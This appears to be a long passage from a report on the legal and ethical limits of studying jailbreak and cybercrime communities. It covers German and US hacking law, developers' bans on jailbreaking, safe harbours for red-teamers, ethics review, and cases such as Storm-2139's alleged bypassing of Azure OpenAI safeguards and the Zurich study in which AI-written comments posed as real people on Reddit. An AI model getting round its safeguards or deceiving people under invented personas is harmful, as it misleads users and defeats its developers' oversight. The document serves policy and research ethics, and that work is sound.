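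German companies and researchers have argued for almost 20 years about section 202c of the criminal code, the "hacker paragraph". It covers people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or sharing passwords or "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The maximum sentence is two years, according to the text quoted in *Positionspapier* (2024) by Partei des Fortschritts, a small political party.

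Critics object that security staff need the same tools as criminals. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court eased this concern in 2009 by reading the section narrowly, holding that it does not cover a program merely because criminals could use it, and that someone who obtains real malware for authorised testing is not preparing a crime. The decision is less helpful to a researcher who gives malware to strangers on a forum, because German law generally treats people as intending a crime if they foresee it and accept that it may happen.

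Researchers can also break section 202a, which covers unauthorised access to protected data. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* that gaining the ability to reach the data is enough, even if the person never looks at it. A good motive does not protect the researcher, so reporting a flaw may amount to a confession. They cite a programmer who was convicted after finding a serious flaw in software from the company Modern Solution. They put the conviction under section 202c, but heise online's *CCC* puts it under 202a, which fits the facts better because the court punished him for gaining access to the data.

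In 2024 the justice ministry drafted a reform that aimed to separate legitimate security research from criminal conduct and to raise penalties for serious attacks (BMJ, 2024). But Kipker noted in *The new cybercriminal law* that the draft would leave section 202c unchanged. The minister thought changing that section was unnecessary because researchers whose access became lawful would no longer be preparing a crime. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known association of hackers, said the reform was not enough.

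The minister's argument works for someone who obtains a tool to test a system and report what she finds, but not for someone who posts the tool to a criminal forum, because other members may use it for access that is still illegal. Parliament never passed the draft. The ministry later said it was still examining how to proceed and gave no timetable, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. In August 2026, *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl, 2026) still described the reform as overdue.

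British companies complain that Germany is one of the countries with less restrictive laws than their own, but work by Petersen and colleagues suggests that German researchers do not see their laws as lenient.

### Marcus Hutchins

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping the spread of WannaCry. Three months later, FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas as he was heading home from a hacking conference. The charges concerned malware he had written before his security career, including Kronos, which stole people's bank logins. A partner had sold the malware.

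In April 2019 Hutchins pleaded guilty to two of the ten charges. One was conspiracy. The other came under the Wiretap Act's rules on interception devices, which also make some malware legally risky to buy. In July a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release, taking into account how he had changed his life.

Hutchins had written malware for a partner to sell, and prosecutors did not charge him for his later research. The case therefore does not support the fear, which some researchers had at the time of his arrest, that analysing malware had become a crime. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided how far the law on interception devices extends to malware.

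The case shows that someone who never attacks a victim can be convicted for writing the code, and that later good work can justify a lighter sentence but is not a defence. A red-teamer who once wrote malware for a forum should speak to a lawyer before telling colleagues about it or travelling to the United States. A researcher considering writing malware now to win members' trust should know that leaving the selling to someone else would offer little legal protection.

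### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. According to the company, members used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software connect to an online service, to get into its Azure OpenAI service. It says they then bypassed the service's safeguards and sold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

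This was a civil case, and Microsoft's account consists of allegations. Its claims included violations of the CFAA, copyright law and racketeering law. The court let the company seize a website the group relied on. Members discussing the case in chat channels began to speculate about one another's identities, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

The lawsuit does not settle whether jailbreaking a model is illegal. Microsoft complained about the bypassed safeguards as well as the stolen keys, but a red-teamer who tests a model through her own account has not stolen a key or sold access.

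The more practical lesson is about shared access. Microsoft divided the group into those who created, supplied and used the tools. Members of jailbreak communities sometimes share links to proxies, servers that forward users' prompts to a model so that the users don't have to pay for it. If a proxy runs on stolen keys, a researcher who knowingly uses it may be accessing the service without authorisation, even if all her prompts are harmless. She is also adding to the bill of the customer whose key was stolen.

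Federal prosecutors might see no point in charging the researcher, but the company could still sue. She should find out who pays for a proxy before sending it any prompts. If she can't find out, she should use her own account and check whether the provider's terms allow the test.

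## Terms of service, account bans and safe harbours

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards without permission. A researcher who copies a jailbreak from a Discord server and tries it through her own paid account is therefore usually breaking a contract. She probably isn't committing a crime if she obtained the account honestly and neither the model's answer nor her use of it is illegal.

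A researcher who breaks a developer's terms of service breaches a contract, and the developer rarely needs a court because it can close her account the same day. Prosecutors handle crimes, and a conviction can mean prison. In the United States the two overlap because the CFAA, the federal hacking law, allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by companies. A developer could argue that breaking its terms made her access unauthorised, and so turn a contract dispute into a hacking claim.

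### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second ban seems to cover even asking dangerous questions only to see whether the model refuses. The policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training rival models, so researchers can't safely read that as permission to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside most of Europe, also forbid bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations".

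Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. People may use Claude to test other computer systems if the owners agree, but this permission doesn't extend to testing Claude's own safeguards. Another rule forbids using Claude to run fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human. Using Claude to run a chatbot like the one Bossi and colleagues sent into underground forums would appear to break this rule.

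Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans circumventing safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational work. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Google's general terms forbid jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". That exception may be of little use, because Google DeepMind excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws.

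| Company | Ways to get permission | Stated penalties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
| Anthropic | Prior authorisation | Warning, limits on use, suspension or termination |
| Google | Its testing programmes, or a discretionary exception | Notices, then restrictions for repeated violations |

### Block, ban, report or sue

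A developer's mildest response is to block the request. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules.

A ban can harm a researcher much more than the test helped her, since she may need the same account for all her other work. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. All three companies accept appeals. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning under another account and forbids other people from lending them one.

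The best-documented ban of a researcher is that of Reid Southen, an artist who tested the image generator Midjourney with the writer Gary Marcus and found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people signing up again. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly his own account, but he and Marcus had published their findings under their names.

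Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection too, but withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. They found that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules. A researcher therefore can't predict from the terms alone whether she will lose her account for running a test.

Developers can also report users to the authorities, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they detect sexual material involving children. Researchers should not test whether a forum's jailbreak produces such material. Generating it can be a crime whatever the purpose, and a company's permission would not change that.

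A company's most drastic option is to sue. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes but let the company seek a court order to stop abuse of its services. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users who break them to cover the company's losses and legal fees. A lawsuit over a few private prompts would make little sense because they would cause hardly any loss, but it might make more sense over a published jailbreak that thousands of people copied.

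Longpre and colleagues also worry about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets companies sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. They point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. Because the newspaper was suing OpenAI, this is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic, but it shows that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as an attack.

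### The 2022 policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It also decided not to prosecute most cases that involved only a breach of contract, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). These two changes make a federal hacking charge unlikely for an honest red-teamer who uses her own account.

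Under the policy, good-faith research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use what she learns mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

This definition fits software better than it fits AI models. Someone testing a website might try to read another customer's records, which is plainly unauthorised access. A researcher testing a model often wants to know whether it will explain how to make a weapon or write racist abuse. She uses her own account and the normal interface, and she sees nobody else's data. It isn't clear that a model writing abuse counts as a "security flaw". If it doesn't, the policy doesn't protect her, though it is also harder to see how she broke the hacking law.

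Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, told Johnson that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026). HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, had asked the department for further guidance on AI.

The policy also doesn't protect red-teamers from the risks they are most likely to face. It doesn't affect civil claims under the CFAA, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*, and Ahn and Contarino (2022) likewise warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* that researchers might still face civil liability. The policy also can't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

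### The proposal for two safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise, by law or contract, not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. They proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and not to ban their accounts.

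Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up claims under the DMCA and waive any of its terms that restricted the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise a researcher's account. It would offer a proper appeal and restore any account it had closed by mistake. It would also run an access programme in which independent reviewers, not the company alone, judged applications.

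In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would break the law. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

One objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Somebody who sold a jailbreak or used it for fraud would have broken the rules and would lose the protection. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come months after the event, but it works badly for account bans. A developer has to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone asking about nerve agents, and an honest tester's prompts look just like a terrorist's.

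The proposal therefore handles accounts differently. Universities or non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers in advance and give them access through their own API keys, provided the organisations take responsibility for any misuse. Meta already shares social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Alternatively, the developer could ban researchers first and let them appeal to an independent reviewer. Vetting in advance is safer for the developer, but a university responsible for misuse has a reason to turn down the riskiest projects, and hobbyists from jailbreak servers may find nobody to vouch for them.

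The fear of bans also affects what people study. In informal discussions, red-teamers told Longpre and colleagues that they might choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Some shared results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could publish. As the group admits, its sample left out people whom the risk had put off entirely, so the findings probably understate the problem.

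More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported some progress. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety, and Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks. But they found that uncertainty about when and how to report a flaw could deter people from reporting it, and they wanted governments to require safe harbours if companies would not offer them. OpenAI currently bans unsolicited safety testing, so it is unclear how far an uninvited academic could rely on its earlier promise.

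### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can add to their bounty or disclosure programmes. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The organisation also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work.

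The statement covers the tests that the Justice Department's policy leaves in doubt. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for its customers, lists safety bypasses and unintended outputs among the things researchers may look for. HackerOne also holds that an organisation may not withdraw the protection retroactively and should not decide by itself whether somebody acted in good faith. The rule on good faith addresses a complaint by Longpre and colleagues about Meta and Anthropic, which had both reserved "sole discretion" over that decision.

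HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any organisation that has adopted the statement. It lists Anthropic, Uber, Goldman Sachs and others as customers, but customers haven't necessarily adopted it. Adoption is voluntary, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default in new programmes. A researcher has to look for the AI badge on each programme's page and check that the model she wants to test is in scope, because adopting the statement doesn't add any systems to the programme.

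The promise also covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model. The bank can promise not to sue a tester who gets the chatbot to misbehave, but it can't promise anything on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI might cut off the bank's access if it saw repeated jailbreak attempts, so a careful bank would warn OpenAI first.

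Account bans are another weak point. HackerOne's summary of the promises doesn't mention bans, although an exemption from the terms might imply that the company won't close an account for permitted tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that safe harbours protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they disclose flaws responsibly and don't take sensitive information. Developers could make both promises by contract without waiting for legislation.

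### Ten state bills

Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours for security research, examined ten AI bills from seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers, mainly by requiring them to plan for catastrophic risks. None creates liability for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

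Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. A Michigan bill, for example, would require developers to plan for attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no exception for those the system's owner has agreed to. The bills concern disasters, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which no authorised test would approach. But a company's filters have to act on what a request might lead to, before anyone knows how much damage it will do. Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference, and notes that AI companies were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

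Connecticut's law is the most helpful. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, and developers need not plan for it as one. But developers can still refuse the request or ban the user, so the law does not provide a safe harbour.

The definition helps someone who uses Claude to test a client's network more than someone who tests Claude itself, because the client can authorise that test but only Anthropic can authorise tests of Claude. Even without authorisation, a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text should fall outside the definition, because it would not normally impair any data or system.

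### Invited and uninvited testers

The safest way to test a model is at its developer's invitation. OpenAI runs a bug bounty for security flaws and, according to Johnson, a network of outside red-teamers chosen from applicants. It commissions their work and decides which members to use, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate access programme to study safety and misuse.

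In one round of its bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, Anthropic (2025) offered invited testers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system. Unlike outsiders with ordinary accounts, these testers had permission, early access and the offer of payment. Anthropic could also fix the flaws they found before releasing the system. A follow-up programme began that May. The company now also runs verification programmes through which people doing cybersecurity or life-science work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

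Some evaluators work even more closely with a developer, under an agreement that gives them access to its internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into such agreements so that evaluators don't soften their conclusions for fear of legal trouble. Negotiating one takes time and money, and the protection covers only work within the agreed scope.

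That limit is the main drawback of all testing by invitation. Anthropic's bounty paid for jailbreaks related to weapons, so it gave nobody a reason to look for plagiarism, and Midjourney is unlikely to have commissioned Southen's study. Companies also choose whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps people get into its programmes, while other applicants may hear nothing. Independent testers can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, and they see the product as ordinary users do.

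Independent testers can avoid bans by downloading an open model and running it themselves, which is one reason so much early research used Meta's Llama. Llama 2's licence still had conditions, including one that ended a user's rights if she used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model may also fail on ChatGPT, where separate filters may check questions and answers. Outsiders are therefore most useful for finding problems that companies haven't asked about, and the most dangerous tests are better left to people with permission.

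### Jailbreaks that come from a forum

None of these protections depends mainly on who invented a technique. HackerOne defines good faith by the tester's purpose, the care she takes and what she does with the results. If a programme covers jailbreaks, a researcher can probably test one she copied from Discord just as she could test her own.

An AI company's permission to test a prompt doesn't excuse how a researcher obtained it. If she used a stolen login to enter a forum, or paid a seller under sanctions, the company's promise not to sue doesn't protect her from legal action by the forum's members or the government. Nor does it protect her from an ethical complaint that she deceived someone to get the prompt.

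A researcher who finds a jailbreak prompt on a forum may not need to test it. In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms or forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information related to biological threats. She could send in such a prompt with a note of where she saw it. An invitation to report isn't permission to try the prompt, so she should ask before doing that. Reporting it untested may waste some of the company's time if it doesn't work, but that is a small drawback compared with risking her account and generating the information herself.

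Sharing the results on the forum is much harder to protect. In its disclosure policy, as Johnson quotes it, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even "the existence" of a flaw to a third party without notice. The rules that Longpre and colleagues propose would keep the details confidential until the agreed date. Replying "this still works" to the member who posted the prompt would probably break both, and it would be difficult to present as good-faith research. A researcher who expects to be obliged to give the forum an answer should settle that with the developer before she starts.

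### Who controls the findings

Developers have a good reason to want confidentiality, because a jailbreak can spread faster than they can block it. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate timing so that publication doesn't harm its services, customers or others. Developers also have a commercial reason, as Anthropic learned when an unpublished report led to the suspension of Fable 5.

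Researchers object that the company with the most to lose from a finding also controls its publication. If researchers can't share methods, others can't repeat the work, and several teams may spend months discovering the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues also warn that excessive caution delays the most sensitive findings, which are often the ones the public most needs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's compromise, which would keep the prompt secret but let the researcher describe the problem after a deadline, might satisfy both sides. Protecting her afterwards is harder, because the company may respect her right to publish and still close her account or quietly stop inviting her to test new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that developers promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. A researcher could insist on such a promise before signing a confidentiality agreement,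 though if the invitations stopped, she might have trouble proving that the company had broken it.

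## What ethics boards review and what they miss

A developer can give a researcher permission to test its model, but not to study the people who shared the jailbreak. At a university, that permission usually comes from an ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people. American boards, known as institutional review boards (IRBs), follow federal regulations called the Common Rule. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes, reject it or stop it after it has begun. But it has no authority over work outside the rule's definition of research on human subjects, which includes much red-teaming.

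### What triggers a review

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information in either of two ways:

- Interaction or intervention: the researcher communicates with the person, or manipulates his surroundings for the purposes of the study.
- Identifiable private information: the researcher obtains, uses or generates information that someone could readily link to him, and that he could reasonably expect to stay unrecorded or unpublished.

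Copying posts from a public forum usually meets neither condition. The researcher's program contacts nobody, and people who post on an open forum have little reason to expect that their posts will go unrecorded. The ethics board that considered Shen and colleagues' study took the same view of six Discord servers. Posts on an invitation-only server with thirty members could well be private, so an ethics board should see the plan before the researcher joins.

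A researcher who asks a seller a question is interacting with him, but the seller is a human subject only if the answer is about him. Asking what a month's access costs doesn't meet that test because the answer is about a product, but asking how he got into the business does. Asking whether he still has access to a stolen database concerns both the product and the seller, and his answer could help convict him.

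Buying a tool may involve less contact with a seller than asking about it. If a researcher pays on a website and downloads a file, she learns nothing about a living person, so the board has nothing to review, even though her money goes to a criminal. Lin and colleagues got approval for their purchases, but they also exchanged messages with sellers.

A researcher who tests a forum's jailbreak on her own account is working with a model and no human subject. That could change if the model revealed private details about a real person, such as a medical diagnosis.

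Even when a board reviews a study, the Common Rule limits what it may consider. Members weigh the risks to subjects against the likely benefits to subjects and to knowledge, but they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. Suppose a researcher interviews jailbreakers and publishes their prompts. The people most at risk are strangers who may receive more convincing phishing emails. Because they are not subjects, the board could properly approve the study without considering its main danger. For this reason, the Menlo Report recommends that reviewers ask whether a project could harm anyone, not only its subjects.

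### Exemptions and waivers of consent

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the Common Rule. One exemption covers interviews and the observation of public behaviour if the researcher's records would not readily identify the subjects. It also applies if disclosing the subjects' answers would not expose them to prosecution or damage their finances, jobs or reputations, but this will rarely be true of fraudsters. If neither condition holds, a board must at least check how the researcher will protect the subjects' privacy.

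The interview exemption does not mention deception, so read literally, it could cover a chat in which the researcher uses a persona, provided they keep no identifying details. A cautious board would probably want to review the study anyway, because a neighbouring exemption, for harmless experiments on adults, allows deception only if participants have agreed in advance to be misled.

Another exemption covers private information that is now publicly available, and doesn't require the researcher to promise not to identify people. It could arguably apply to the leaked private messages from nulled.io. *Entanglement* (Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a researcher could learn about forum users by matching usernames on a lawful internet marketing forum with those on criminal forums. At least 7.2% of the marketing forum's users had also posted on the criminal forums. Most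 of them took only a limited part there, and some may have had innocent reasons to be there. The Common Rule probably did not govern this study, since the researchers worked mainly outside the United States, but an American team could do much the same using public data, without contacting anyone.

If a study is not exempt, the researcher needs her subjects' consent unless the board waives it. A waiver has five conditions:

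1. The study poses no more than minimal risk to subjects, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life.
2. The researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If she uses identifiable private information, she could not practicably use an anonymous version.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, she tells the subjects about the study afterwards.

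The first condition is the hardest to meet on a criminal forum. A member who describes an ongoing fraud might go to prison if police obtained the researcher's notes. Showing the board that the notes contain nothing that identifies him would be more convincing than arguing that he already runs that risk every day. It would be odd to give people less protection because their lives are already dangerous.

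British universities review more of this work. In *Ethical Approaches to Studying Cybercrime*, Pickering, Roth and Webber examined guidance from UK universities, funders and professional bodies. They report that cybercrime research requires ethical approval and counts as high risk. A British researcher may therefore have to apply for approval before copying a public forum when an American would not. Researchers may deceive people or study them without their consent if they can justify it. But they found little guidance written specifically for cybercrime, and committees interpret the general principles differently, so one university might approve a plan that another would reject.

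Canada's main policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, comes from the three federal research funding agencies and applies to all research on people at the institutions they fund, including projects that others pay for. Like the Common Rule, it makes an exception for public information, but its guidance specifically asks for review when researchers want identifiable information from online groups with restricted membership. A Canadian who wanted to study an invitation-only jailbreak server would therefore have to apply for review, while an American and her board might first have to decide whether the posts were private.

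### The University of Minnesota and Linux

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers of Linux, a free operating system, would notice deliberately planted security flaws. Anyone can propose a change to Linux's code, called a patch, and maintainers check it before accepting it. Wu and Lu sent patches they called "hypocrite commits", which appeared to fix small problems but would have created openings for an attacker. According to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), they sent four that August. One turned out to be a valid fix, and none got past review.

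The researchers had not asked the maintainers for permission. Lu, Wu and Pakki (2021) explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* that asking would have put the maintainers on the lookout for bad patches. The researchers also had not applied to their university's board beforehand, because they did not regard the project as human research, according to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*. After people complained, Lu approached the board, which agreed that such projects were not subject to its review, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021).

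A board could reasonably have called the maintainers human subjects, because sending someone a patch is a form of communication, and whether they spot the flaw in it is information about how well they do their job. The board may, understandably, have found otherwise because the study was about a way of checking code rather than any particular maintainer.

The paper also passed peer review at a leading conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, with scores in the top 5% of submissions (Corbet, 2021, *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*). After news of the acceptance spread, four outside researchers complained to the chairs in November 2020, according to a comment by one of them on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Five months later the conference still had not dropped the paper.

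The maintainers reacted in April 2021 by banning the entire university from contributing to Linux. According to Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*, they also began to undo and recheck 190 patches from the group's other projects, which the researchers said were genuine repairs. The maintainers found no deliberately flawed code in the main version of Linux. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, demanded that the researchers withdraw the paper. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it in a letter to the conference and admitted that they should not have studied the community without its consent. The university also apologised.

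Reading four short patches can't have taken any one maintainer much effort, so a board that considered only individuals might have found the risk minimal. The study did more harm to the community, which had to check 190 other patches, and to uninvolved Minnesota researchers, who could no longer contribute. Linux also depends on maintainers being willing to accept help from strangers, and the experiment gave them a reason to trust strangers less. Because of that damage, Zent and colleagues at the same university still couldn't include Linux developers in their workshops years later.

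The researchers could have avoided much of this without giving the test away. When a company hires red-teamers, usually only a few managers know about the exercise. Wu and Lu could have asked one or two senior maintainers to approve the plan, keep it secret and make sure no bad patch went through. The other maintainers would still not have consented, but somebody they trusted would have been looking after their interests.

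### The University of Zurich and r/changemyview

The Minnesota board found that it had nothing to review. An ethics committee at the University of Zurich reviewed the plan, but the researchers went ahead without following all of its advice. They worked on r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to change their minds. Anyone who succeeds earns a point called a delta.

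The Zurich team wanted to know how persuasive AI models could be. Between November 2024 and March 2025 it posted more than 1,700 comments from several accounts without telling anyone that an AI had written them. Some comments responded only to the original post. For others, a second model first read the poster's history and guessed details such as age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which were used to tailor the argument. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Some accounts claimed invented experiences. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

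The committee called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The experiment could not follow the last piece of advice because the subreddit's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. But the university explained that the committee's assessments were only recommendations. According to the moderators, the team also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

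American boards have more power over the studies they review. Under the Common Rule, researchers normally need the board's agreement before they change an approved study, and the board can suspend a study that departs from the terms it approved.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologise, tighten its oversight and stop the team from publishing. They objected that members had come to talk to other people and had not agreed to be experimented on. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the study was valuable and its risks minimal. The moderators made the affair public in April 2025, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews, including consultation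 with online communities before a study begins.

The university may have been right that most people who argued with the accounts came to little harm, though someone who confided in an account posing as a rape survivor may have been harmed more. The damage to the forum was more obvious. It works only if members believe that the person trying to change their mind is sincere, and after the disclosure even members who had never encountered a fake account had reason to doubt everyone's sincerity. Zent and colleagues argue that existing rules protect individual subjects fairly well but were not designed to protect communities.

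Whether damage to trust matters on an attacker forum depends on the forum's purpose. The public benefits when fraudsters stop trusting one another. But hobbyists who share jailbreaks for fun lose something worthwhile if they start to suspect every newcomer of being a researcher, and they may also stop sharing what they find with anyone who could fix it.

### What security conferences demand

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 security researchers and the rules of the four leading security conferences. Two of the four set up their own ethics committees in 2022, which interviewees attributed partly to the hypocrite commits in the Minnesota case. These committees question authors and recommend a decision, but the conference chairs decide whether to reject a paper.

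The strictest rules applied to the 2026 Security Symposium of USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences. Every paper had to include an ethics appendix of up to one page, and chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. By default, authors had to list everyone the work might affect, including companies, the research team and society at large. They then had to describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them, and give separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it.

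USENIX's requirements cover much of what the Common Rule leaves out. A researcher who bought a criminal chatbot would have to consider the people defrauded by the chatbot's other customers, even though a board might have found no human subject in the study. USENIX also did not accept a board's approval as sufficient, because boards often know little about security research. Authors without access to a board had to say so if their work would have needed approval elsewhere.

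Several of the rules bear directly on work in attacker communities:

- Precedent: authors could not rely on earlier studies having done the same thing, as Lin and colleagues partly did for their purchases.
- Deception: authors had to explain why it was necessary, and should generally tell participants about it afterwards.
- Terms of service: authors who broke a company's terms had to have weighed the risks and concluded that it was appropriate, though they could leave the details out of the paper.
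- The research team: junior members had to be free to make their own decisions about risks such as reading disturbing material.

USENIX recommends a 2023 paper by Kohno, Acar and Loh, *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, which uses invented dilemmas to compare two kinds of moral reasoning. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, while deontologists ask whether it respects people's rights and the researcher's duties to them. In one dilemma, researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device whose manufacturer no longer exists, so nobody can repair it. An attack is very unlikely, but patients who hear about the flaw might have the device removed, which would be more dangerous than keeping it. A consequentialist would therefore not tell patients. A deontologist might argue that they have a right to know about a flaw in a device inside their own bodies. Kohno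 and colleagues do not try to settle which is correct.

The same disagreement can arise after covert research. Suppose a researcher has spent three months under a persona on a jailbreak server with 200 members and must decide whether to tell them. A consequentialist might advise silence, because it seems to hurt nobody, while telling members may upset them and make the server less welcoming to other researchers. That argument is weaker if she plans to publish a paper, since members may recognise their server in it and would then be upset both by the study and by her having hidden it. A deontologist would say that the members are entitled to know that she recorded them, and to ask her to delete their posts. USENIX expects authors to explain their choice when the two approaches disagree, so she could not present only the argument that suited her.

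Conference rules can encourage paperwork more than thought. Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX first required an ethics section, for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some of their interviewees warned that more regulation would lead authors to have a language model write the section. For 2027, USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, although it strongly encourages one and may still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects most studies that use established methods to need little ethical analysis. That is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but authors who regard buying malware or using a persona as established methods might conclude that they needn't say much about either.

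The more basic problem is that a conference sees a study only when it is finished, so it can refuse to publish the results but can't protect anyone the research has already harmed. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, from the language-technology conference NAACL, makes this point and argues that most of the review should happen before submission.

### Researchers without a board

Many people who study attacker communities don't answer to an ethics board. The Common Rule applies to research that the US federal government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so a security company or AI laboratory that pays for its own research can usually put an employee on a criminal forum under a persona without asking a board. Red-teaming meant only to improve one product might not count as research under the rule, because its purpose is not generalizable knowledge. An independent jailbreaker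 who posts results on social media doesn't have to meet a conference's ethics requirements either. Some academics also work without review, since many countries have no ethics boards.

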